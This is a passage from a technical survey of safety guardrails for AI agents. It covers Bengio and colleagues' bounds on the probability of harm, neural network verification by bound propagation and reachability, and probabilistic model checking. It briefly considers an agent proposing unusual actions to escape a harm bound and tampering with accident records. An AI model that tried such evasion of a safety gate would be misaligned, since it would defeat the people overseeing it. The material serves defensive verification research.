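Both factors are defined over bands of predictors with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. The theorem assumes $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, so the dangerous fraction of each band after training is at most $R_{\text{shell}} C_{\text{bad}}$, and so is the average over bands. How useful this bound is depends on whether the factors are small.

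Bengio and colleagues argue that harmful predictors are rare because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, which takes 100 wrongly approved turns with each person. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real networks tend to make related mistakes together, so a single blind spot, such as underrating the harm in friendly conversation, could account for all 10,000. The paper similarly acknowledges that its argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

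Nobody can compute either factor in practice, as Bengio and colleagues state. Searching for dangerous predictors might show that a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but a failed search would not confirm the value. Even if both factors were known, the bound would be a probability over training runs, but a verifier deciding whether the cart may enter an aisle needs the probability of collision for that action.

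The theorem also does not cover harm from honest errors due to too little data or computation, or from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. It measures danger by the posterior, which may differ from the truth. If the warehouse has no records of accidents on wet floors, $P_n$ may itself rate a wet floor as safe, and a predictor that agrees with $P_n$ will not count as dangerous. The broader safety argument depends on the further assumption that the guardrail would keep total harm within $A_{\text{safe}}$ even if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Checking outputs one at a time does not guarantee this, because many small permitted increases in risk can add up.

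### A bound on the true probability of harm

In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues directly address the gap between the posterior and the truth. They look for a number that a verifier could compute from the posterior and use as an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

They assume a countable set of theories, meaning that the theories could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a positive prior for the true theory $\tau^*$. The data are independent draws from $\tau^*$, and no two theories give the same distribution over observations. Each observation then tends to favour $\tau^*$ over any given rival. For example, if the real chance of going from near to collision is 0.1, each visit to the near state multiplies the odds against a theory that puts it at 0.3 by a geometric average of about 1.12, or roughly a hundredfold over forty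 visits. Infinitely many rivals require a more careful argument, but a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob ensures that the posterior of $\tau^*$ tends to 1. So, with probability 1, there is some number of observations $N$ after which $\tau^*$ always has a higher posterior than any other theory.

Write $h_\tau$ for the probability of harm from a proposed action according to theory $\tau$. Define the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ as the one that maximises posterior times harm, $P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau$. After $N$ observations,

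$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}.$$

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than $\tau^*$, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ maximises the product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h_{\tau^*} \le h_{\tilde\tau}$, so the true probability of harm is at most what the cautious theory predicts.

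The same $N$ works for every action, so an agent cannot escape the bound by proposing an unusual one. But $N$ is unknown, and the general result gives no rate from which to estimate it, so a verifier cannot tell whether the bound already holds. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic. After $N$ observations, the theory with the highest posterior is the true one, and a verifier could use its prediction instead. The cautious theory is useful mainly before then, because the derivation requires only that $\tau^*$ be at least as probable as $\tilde\tau$, which may be true long before $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior.

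In an open world, it is a strong assumption that the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues give an example where it fails. A coin is fair, but the only theories with positive prior put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other. With a richer set of theories, the posterior may settle on those closest to the truth overall, but they can still be badly wrong about a rare accident.

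### When the data are not independent

An agent's choices affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1. But if the true theory has prior $p_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta p_0$, however long the agent runs.

The proof tracks $W_t$, the inverse of the true theory's posterior after $t$ observations. An observation $z$ multiplies $W_t$ by the probability of $z$ averaged over all theories, divided by its probability under $\tau^*$. The expected factor weights each outcome by its probability under $\tau^*$, which cancels the denominator and leaves probabilities that sum to at most 1. So $W_t$ does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$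 times its starting value.

A verifier can use this by ranking the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the guardrail's threshold.) If $\alpha < \delta p_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is in the retained set at every step, so the largest harm that any retained theory predicts is an upper bound on the true harm.

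This bound holds from the first observation, so it doesn't depend on the unknown $N$, but the verifier needs a lower limit on the prior of the true theory. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, and its prior is $2^{-100}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\alpha$ has to be below about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. The retained set may then include extremely improbable theories, and the verifier blocks the action if any one of them predicts disaster.

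The set-based version also handles faulty records better. Suppose $H$ means that harm occurred in one theory and that someone recorded harm in another. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. The theorem for independent draws excludes such pairs, but the set-based version allows them and, for small enough $\alpha$, very probably retains both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

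### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A list of ten zeros and ones describes each arm, and a hidden list of the same kind determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each pull adds random noise with variance 1. The agent sees the descriptions of the arms and must infer the hidden list. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists is a theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail.

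They compared four guardrails, each of which rejected a pull if its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeded a limit $C$. One used the cautious theory, one the retained set, and one the posterior average. The fourth, a "cheating" guardrail, used the true theory. For small $C$, the posterior average led to no deaths and the cheating guardrail to almost none. With $C = 0.1$, even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each amount to a 93% chance of an explosion. The guardrail based on the retained set rejected almost every pull when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and hardly any when it was close to 1. For intermediate values, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the posterior average. The cautious-theory guardrail, whose assumption of independent data was false here, was about as strict as the retained set with a low $\alpha$.

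So the cautious bounds had no clear advantage over the average. But the setting favours averaging, because the simulation drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and nobody can arrange such a match outside a simulation. The experiment also did not need to approximate the posterior, since a computer can easily update 1,024 probabilities one by one.

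For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability here, $\alpha$ would have to be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. In a separate test without a guardrail, the retained set's estimate exceeded the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees, even for large $\alpha$. But most of these overestimates came from fairly safe pulls. For pulls with a true risk of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

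### Two theories, two answers

The difference between the average and the cautious bound is easiest to see with only two theories. Suppose the cart proposes a new route, and the warehouse's records leave these possibilities:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route is clear | 0.999 | 0.000001 | about 0.000001 |
| The route crosses a blind corner | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

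The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.0005. The blind-corner theory has the larger product, so it is the cautious theory, and its probability of harm, 0.5, is the cautious bound. With a ceiling of 0.001, a verifier that uses the average approves the route, and one that uses the cautious bound blocks it. The average understates the danger a thousandfold if there is a blind corner, and the cautious bound blocks the route unnecessarily if there isn't.

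The cautious bound can also change abruptly. The blind-corner theory remains the cautious one until its posterior falls below about two in a million. Then the other theory becomes the cautious one, and the bound drops from 0.5 to 0.000001, while the average hardly changes. A verifier that relies on the cautious theory therefore needs accurate posteriors for very improbable theories, which appear least often in a network's training data.

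Sampling from the posterior is a poor way to find such theories. Even a perfect sampler would miss the blind corner in 1,000 draws about 37% of the time. If the blind corner's posterior were one in 100,000, it would still be the cautious theory, but 1,000 draws would miss it 99% of the time. The predictor in the 2026 design does not solve this, because $Q(H \mid x)$ approximates the average and does not show which theory contributed the 0.0005.

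To compute the cautious bound, a verifier must be able to evaluate any theory's prior, likelihood and predicted harm, and then maximise their product over all theories. It doesn't need the posterior's normalising constant, which is the same for every theory and so doesn't affect which product is largest. The set-based bound requires more, because whether a theory belongs to the set depends on the combined posterior of all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues consider this set much harder to approximate than the posterior.

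One proposal is to train a network to sample at a low temperature, so that it mostly draws the highest-scoring theories. A GFlowNet could do this with a reward that includes the predicted harm. Such a search might well find the blind corner, and one plausible, dangerous theory may be reason enough to stop the cart. Approving the cart is harder, because the verifier must establish that no theory with a larger product predicts more harm, and the search may have missed such a theory.

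## A neural network built so that its outputs can be bounded

Some neural network verifiers process a whole set of inputs at once, rather than searching case by case, and compute bounds that hold for the network's output on every input in the set. This makes a third view of the world model possible, in which the model is a neural network that learns from data. Its designers choose an architecture whose outputs a verifier can bound. Nobody has to write the model by hand, and the proof doesn't depend on which cases a sampler draws.

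The main argument for this view is that the difficulty of a proof depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network into an equivalent one for which the same property is harder to prove. Designers can also make proofs easier. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a network generally has a close approximation for which even the simplest bounding method succeeds, though the known construction is probably exponentially large. The practical hope is that a network of modest size, made of well-chosen parts, will be easy enough to bound.

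### Bound propagation

A simple network alternates two operations. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. An activation function, such as $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, then acts on each sum separately. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, works through the network as follows:

1. Give each input $x_i$ a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$.
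2. For each weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, find the upper limit by using $u_i$ wherever the weight is positive and $l_i$ wherever it is negative. Swap the two for the lower limit.
3. Apply ReLU to both limits. This is valid because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.
4. Treat the results as the inputs of the next layer, and continue to the output.

Every step encloses all the values that can occur, so the final interval contains every possible output. It may also contain many impossible ones. Take $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and

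$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

which is just the absolute value of $x$. Each term lies in $[0, 1]$, so interval arithmetic puts $y$ in $[0, 2]$, although the true range is $[0, 1]$. For $y$ to equal 2, $x$ would have to be 1 in the first term and $-1$ in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it keeps only the limits of each term and discards the fact that both depend on the same $x$.

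Splitting the input at zero solves the problem. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first term is 0 and the second lies in $[0, 1]$. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the first term lies in $[0, 1]$ and the second is 0. The sum therefore lies in $[0, 1]$ on each half, and so on the whole interval $[-1, 1]$.

### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

A linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence on $x$ by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies in $[l, u]$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

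$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first term and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. When the verifier adds them, $x$ cancels and the upper limit is exactly 1, with no splitting. The lower limit depends on the slopes of the lower lines. If both terms use the same slope, $x$ cancels again and the limit is 0. If the first term uses slope 1 and the second uses slope 0, the bound is $y \ge x$, which allows $-1$ and is worse than interval arithmetic. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so a verifier can adjust them by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving.

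If the bound is still too loose, branch and bound divides the problem into subproblems. The verifier computes bounds for each one and splits it again if they don't prove the property. If it finds a real counterexample, the property is false and the search ends. The verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split on the sign of a ReLU's input, which makes the ReLU linear in each subproblem. Each split can double the number of subproblems, so tight bounds early on save a great deal of work. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition, as in the previous year, combined branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

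Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared four bounding methods on a simulated car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. Each method computed an interval for the margin by which the car meets its specification. These are averages over ten sets of starting states:

| Method | Width of the interval | Seconds per set |
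|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| Linear relaxation, cheaper variant | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| Linear relaxation, full backward variant | 0.23 | 98 |
| Star sets (regions with linear constraints) | 0.21 | 149 |

Interval arithmetic needs so little computation that a verifier could try to make up for its loose bounds by splitting the starting states more finely. This failed on another task, balancing a pole on a cart. Interval arithmetic analysed about 133,000 sets and certified none of the starting states. In the same time, the less computationally demanding form of linear relaxation analysed about 14,000 sets and certified 73% of the starting states.

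### Reachability in a closed loop

A car's braking changes what its camera sees next, so the verifier has to analyze the car, camera and controller together as a loop. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) described direct verification of such systems as impractical because images have too many dimensions and there was no mathematical model of what a camera would see from a given state. A neural world model can serve as that model by generating an image for each state.

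The most thorough test of this idea so far is a study by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. In their braking task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and speed $v$, and a controller chooses a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1 twenty times a second. One step of $\delta = 0.05$ seconds changes the state to

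$$d' = d - \delta v, \qquad v' = v - \delta\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

Forward reachability starts from a box of states, say distances of 20 to 20.6 metres and speeds of 10 to 10.3 metres per second. The verifier bounds all the images the world model can generate from the box, then all the distances the controller's perception network can estimate from those images, and then all the braking commands. If the commands lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the next box runs from 19.485 to 20.1 metres and from about 9.77 to 10.12 metres per second. The verifier then repeats the process from the new box. The cell is safe if the upper limit on speed reaches zero while the lower limit on distance is still positive.

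The boxes tend to grow. In this example, the speed interval widens from 0.3 to 0.354 metres per second in one step. If the range of commands stayed that wide for fifty steps, the interval would widen to 3 metres per second. Some of this growth is real, because different states require different braking, and some comes from loose bounds. A box also pairs every distance with every speed, including combinations that no car starting in the original box could reach. This is the absolute-value problem again, repeated over many steps. Symbolic analysis reduces it by treating several steps as one large network and bounding them together, but this takes much more computation.

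Backward reachability starts from the collision states and computes a set containing every state that could lead to a collision in the time left. Akinwande and colleagues run the forward analysis to an intermediate step and show that the box at that step does not overlap the backward set. Neither analysis has to cover the whole journey, so the errors have less time to build up.

Geng and colleagues found that the bounds on the camera model and controller together caused an average of 67% to 78% of the looseness, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the largest boxes, the camera model and controller caused 83% to 96%. A world model that is easy to bound therefore lets the verifier use fewer, larger boxes.

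### A world model designed for the verifier

In the study by Akinwande and colleagues, the network replaces only the camera, and simple equations still describe the car's motion. Earlier studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that get their variety from a vector of random noise. The noise has no physical meaning, so no one can tell which weather or lighting conditions a proof over a range of noise values covers.

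Their model instead takes the state and a few latent variables, each a physical quantity with a stated range, and these ranges together form a box of conditions. The colour version has one latent variable, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. An auditor can read that range and object, for example, that the proof does not cover fog. The latent variable can take a new value at every step, so the proof covers a sun that jumps across the sky between frames. This is sound but may loosen the bounds, as a credal set does when it lets the quality of a brake change from one visit to the next.

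The state passes through a linear layer and three stages that each double the resolution, ending in a 32-by-32 image. The stages use convolutions, ReLU and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales values with statistics that stay fixed after training, so the verifier can treat it as an affine operation. Layer normalisation, which most language models use in some form, recomputes the statistics from each input and divides by them. Akinwande and colleagues avoided it because verifiers compute only loose bounds on that division.

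The sun's altitude enters by rescaling and shifting the image and the last set of features. Rescaling multiplies two quantities that both vary, and a product is not linear. The verifier encloses it with a McCormick relaxation. If $a \ge a_l$ and $b \ge b_l$, then $(a - a_l)(b - b_l) \ge 0$, which rearranges to

$$ab \;\ge\; a_l b + b_l a - a_l b_l.$$

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, which is sound but can be loose. For example, when $a = b$ in $[-1, 1]$, it allows the product to be $-1$, although a square is never negative. The model has only two layers of this kind.

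The colour model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. It was trained on frames from 150 simulated drives, with no adjustment to suit the controller or the verifier. On frames not used in training, it was more accurate than a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. So, at least for this simple scene, a design that suits the verifier did not reduce accuracy.

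### The emergency-braking results

The benchmark covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. For each cell, the procedure first simulates 5,000 random starting points. If any leads to a confirmed collision, the whole cell counts as falsified. The remaining cells go through forward analysis with progressively finer splitting, then symbolic analysis, then backward analysis. A cell that passes counts as verified, and a cell is "resolved" if it is either verified or falsified.

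| Camera model | Verifier | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Earlier method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The earlier method, by Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak, left more than a third of the grayscale benchmark unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of it. Both grayscale runs used the same camera model, Cai, Fan and Bak's 430,000-parameter GAN, so the improvement came from the verification procedure rather than the world model. Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the cells and symbolic analysis only three. Cells that the earlier method could not resolve took nearly all the computing time, about 1,030 GPU-hours.

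The colour run is better evidence for designing the model around the verifier. With the colour GAN, the verification problem did not fit in the processor's memory. With the small world model, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells and had yet to analyse 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. If the last cells are as hard as they were in grayscale, Akinwande and colleagues expect the full benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

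A cell can be falsified even if the controller made no mistake. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from speed $v$ takes about $v^2/15.86$ metres. By this formula, a collision is unavoidable in roughly 32% of the grid. This accounts for most of the falsified cells, so the controller seems to brake nearly as well as the car allows.

The software computes its bounds with ordinary rounding, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds remain sound once rounding errors in the bounding library are included. The guarantee applies to the simulated camera, and no theorem extends it to a real one.

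For the colour run, they also replaced the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, with a convolutional one. Attention lets each part of an image or text draw on information from every other part, and it is the central operation of language models. To measure what the replacement saved, they gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the same region of the grid:

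| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

The two small networks are about equally accurate, so the drop from 120 cells to 55 is a fair estimate of how much attention itself reduces the count. Making the attention network 15 times larger cut the count by a further factor of 5.5 but more than halved the error. These results cover only one region of one benchmark, but they show a clear trade-off, since the most accurate network was the hardest to verify.

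### Models without latent variables, and models that learn as they go

Geng and colleagues left out latent variables. Their world model generates exactly one image for each state and has about 31,000 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes. It gave intervals for the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN. They argue that latent variables harm verification because they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how to bound them and the bounds have to be wide.

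That objection doesn't apply to the sun's altitude. Akinwande and colleagues reply that a deterministic model leaves out the variation that makes vision hard. Some of the narrowing probably comes from covering fewer images, and a proof that covers one image per state cannot rule out a collision caused by glare. Physical latent variables seem better for a safety gate, even though each one adds a dimension for the verifier to split.

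Extra dimensions require more computation. When Geng and colleagues also let the brake's strength and the car's base deceleration vary, halving the box in every dimension produced 16 smaller boxes. They developed a rule that splits only the dimension with the greatest effect on the controller's actions. This reduced the undecided share of the pole-balancing task from 22% to 8%, but 56% of the braking task was still undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor.

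*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Florent Delgrange, February 2026) proposes a different way to make a learned model verifiable. An agent would learn a simplified model of its surroundings, along with an estimate of how far the simplification can be trusted, and a verifier would check the simplified model. For example, if a warehouse delivery robot has never met forklifts on a rarely used shortcut, its learned model might wrongly predict that the shortcut is safe. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified. When the surroundings change, a language model would write a new world model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, and revise it whenever an automatic checker found a fault. This part of the proposal moves back toward an explicit formal model. The paper reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that current estimates of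 the simplification error are conservative and often assume that the agent's data do not change.

### Layers that help and layers that hinder

A verifier can bound the outputs of almost any layer, but the bounds are tighter for some layers than for others. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) lists the operations that suit automatic solvers: affine maps, comparisons, maxima and minima, piecewise-linear activations, thresholds and selection of the $k$ largest values for a fixed $k$. Smooth activations such as tanh are less convenient but still manageable. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain three operations that are much harder to bound.

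Layer normalisation is hard to bound tightly. Suppose a verifier has bounded a centred value between $-1$ and 1 and the standard deviation between 0.01 and 1. Dividing one interval by the other gives a range from $-100$ to 100. But with four values in the layer, the true result can never exceed $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7, because a large value also raises the standard deviation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* tested a replacement without square roots or division. It performed best among the trainable replacements tested in models trained from scratch, but the paper no longer recommends it for large models.

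Attention contributes the other two. It computes scores by multiplying pairs of vectors that both depend on the input, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products and softmax as the reason transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks. Even for two scores between $-1$ and 1, interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on the weights. It divides the largest numerator, 2.72, by the smallest denominator, 0.74, to get an upper bound of 3.7, while the true maximum is 0.88.

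Better mathematics can remove some of this looseness. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that when each score has its own interval, the extreme values of a weighted average occur when every score is at one of its two limits. There are $2^n$ such combinations for $n$ scores, but after sorting the values being averaged, the verifier needs to check only about $n$ of them. The resulting bound is the tightest possible from the score intervals alone, so a verifier could improve on it only by tracking how the scores depend on one another. The method proved more cases on small image classifiers, so part of the gap between attention and convolution may close without any change to the networks.

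### Scale and architecture

The verification competitions show what current tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, so verification tools may now improve quickly.

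The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, comes from a 2022 benchmark in which some problems vary only one pixel. α,β-CROWN solved 80% to 89% of the problems on image classifiers with about 2.5 to 4 million parameters, where every pixel can change slightly, within 100 seconds each. The two vision transformers have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation.

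Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer and 35 million times as many as the colour world model.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its parameter count. The colour GAN has 3.86 million parameters, or about 15 megabytes, yet verifying it needed more memory than a processor with tens of gigabytes had. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set, the number of layers over which slack builds up, and the number of ReLUs whose sign is uncertain. More computing power helps with all of these, but splitting can use it up very quickly.

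Architecture is easier to change than scale, at least in principle, because designers can replace layer normalisation or attention before training begins. It is unclear how much ability a general-purpose model would lose as a result. In image classification, training for provable robustness already lowers accuracy substantially. Ladner and colleagues describe networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that are trained to withstand slight changes to every pixel. Those trained for changes of up to 2 parts in 255 classify 84% to 85% of unaltered photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 60% to 66% stay correctly classified under any such change. For networks trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, accuracy on unaltered photographs falls to 57% to 58%, and the proven share falls to about 35%. Networks trained for accuracy alone classify well over 95% of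 unaltered photographs correctly.

Text adds a further difficulty, because a sentence has no obvious box around it in the way that a range of distances and speeds does. Neither a larger computer nor layers that are easier to bound would remove this difficulty. The competition's safeNLP benchmark makes a box by rewording a sentence in several ways, converting each version to 30 numbers with a language model, and drawing the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on every point in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and many points in the box correspond to no sentence. The best tools solved all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them the classifier failed somewhere in the box.

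Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that directly verifying large general-purpose models poses severe problems of scale and specification. They would use such models to help build explicit world models, and apply formal proof to small components and the interfaces between them. Their view carries some weight because the group includes Ivan Ruchkin, a co-author of the study by Geng and colleagues, and Taylor Johnson, an organiser of the verification competition.

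For a predictor like Bengio's, bound propagation would be useful when a gate has to approve many situations at once. It could show, for example, that the estimate $Q(H \mid x)$ stays below the ceiling for every position of the cart in an aisle. A single query needs no bound, because running the network once gives the estimate. In the braking study, the network is the world model, so a bound on its outputs holds relative to the model by definition. But a neural posterior sampler is meant to approximate the posterior, so even a perfect bound on $Q$ would not show how far $Q$ is from the posterior.

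## Exact and bounded probabilities

If the world model is a finite table of states and probabilities, like the cart's, a verifier can compute the probability of harm exactly. For many richer models it can compute only a bound, and for some of them even a useful bound can take an impractical amount of computation.

### Probabilistic model checking

The cart's table is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions in each state, and each action has its own transition probabilities. Probabilistic model checkers compute probabilities from such models, and PRISM and Storm are two of the best known. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), Storm first expands a short description of the model into a full list of states and transitions, then solves equations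 for the probability of an event. It can then return diagnostic information, such as the policy that makes the event most likely.

When the specification has a deadline, the equations form a recursion. Let $c_k$ and $n_k$ be the probabilities of a collision within $k$ steps from clear and from near. Both start at 0, and

$$c_{k+1} = 0.98\,c_k + 0.02\,n_k, \qquad n_{k+1} = 0.9\,c_k + 0.1.$$

| Steps allowed | From clear | From near |
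|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00396 | 0.1018 |

The chance of a collision within three steps, starting from clear, is therefore 0.00396, or about 1 in 250. The number of possible journeys grows exponentially with the deadline, but the recursion needs only one pass through the table per step.

Without a deadline, the probabilities solve a system of linear equations. In the original table the cart never stops running, so it is certain to collide eventually. Suppose instead that its shift ends with probability 0.01 at each step from clear, which leaves 0.97 for staying clear. The probabilities $c$ and $n$ of ever colliding then satisfy

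$$c = 0.97\,c + 0.02\,n, \qquad n = 0.9\,c + 0.1,$$

and the solution is $c = 1/6$ and $n = 1/4$.

In an MDP, the verifier takes the worst action in each state. The result is the Bellman equation,

$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, x_{s'},$$

with $x_s = 1$ in the collision state. Because of the maximum, the answer is an upper limit for every policy, so the AI that chooses the actions can remain a black box. Linear programming solves these equations precisely in polynomial time, though *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that iterative methods are often much faster in practice.

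All this requires a finite model that someone has written out. Volk and colleagues use a children's game in which players pick sixteen pieces of fruit before a raven arrives, and even that game has about 22,500 states. A language model could help write the model, as *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes, but the checker would still have to store and process every state.

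### Intervals in place of numbers

The calculation also requires the table's probabilities to be exact. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement "often prohibitive in practice", because people usually have to estimate them from data. An interval model, a simple use of credal sets, instead gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit.

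Suppose the warehouse's records show only that the chance $a$ of going from clear to near lies between 0.01 and 0.04, and the chance $b$ of going from near to collision lies between 0.05 and 0.2. In both rows, the remaining probability goes to clear. Repeating the recursion with letters gives $c_2 = ab$, $n_2 = b$ and

$$c_3 = (1-a)\,ab + ab = ab\,(2-a).$$

This increases with both $a$ and $b$, so its extremes occur when both are at their lower limits or both at their upper limits:

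$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 1.99 = 0.000995 \;\le\; c_3 \;\le\; 0.04 \times 0.2 \times 1.96 = 0.01568.$$

The range still holds if $a$ and $b$ change from step to step. Being near a person is never safer than being clear of people, so the upper limits are the worst case at every step.

With more than two possible successors, the verifier has to find the worst distribution that the intervals allow. It first gives each successor its minimum probability, then distributes the remainder starting with the most dangerous successor, raising each to its maximum before moving to the next. Suppose a cart near a person next becomes clear with probability 0.6 to 0.95, stays near with probability 0 to 0.2, and collides with probability 0.05 to 0.2. The minimums add up to 0.65. Of the remaining 0.35, 0.15 goes to collision and 0.2 to near, so the worst distribution is 0.6 for clear, 0.2 for near and 0.2 for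 collision. Repeating this choice at every update is robust value iteration, which PRISM and Storm implement, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

Intervals are useful even when the physics is known perfectly. If a verifier divides the warehouse floor into cells, the chance of a collision depends on where the cart is within its cell, so each pair of cells has a range of transition probabilities. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) uses interval Markov chains to represent these ranges and computes bounds because the exact probability cannot be obtained.

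A sound range can serve a safety gate better than a precise number with weak support. With a ceiling of 0.01 on the three-step risk, the original table's 0.00396 would open the gate. But if 0.02 and 0.1 are only someone's best guesses, the real values could be 0.04 and 0.2. The risk would then be 0.01568, about four times the computed figure and well over the ceiling. The interval calculation keeps the gate closed at 0.01 but would open it at a ceiling of 0.02, because the risk stays below 0.02 for all values in the intervals. The calculation also helps show which measurements would be useful. If further braking tests narrowed $b$ to between 0.08 and 0.12, the upper limit would fall to about 0.0094, and the cart could run under the 0.01 ceiling. These results depend on the intervals being right, and intervals estimated from finite records hold only with some level of confidence.

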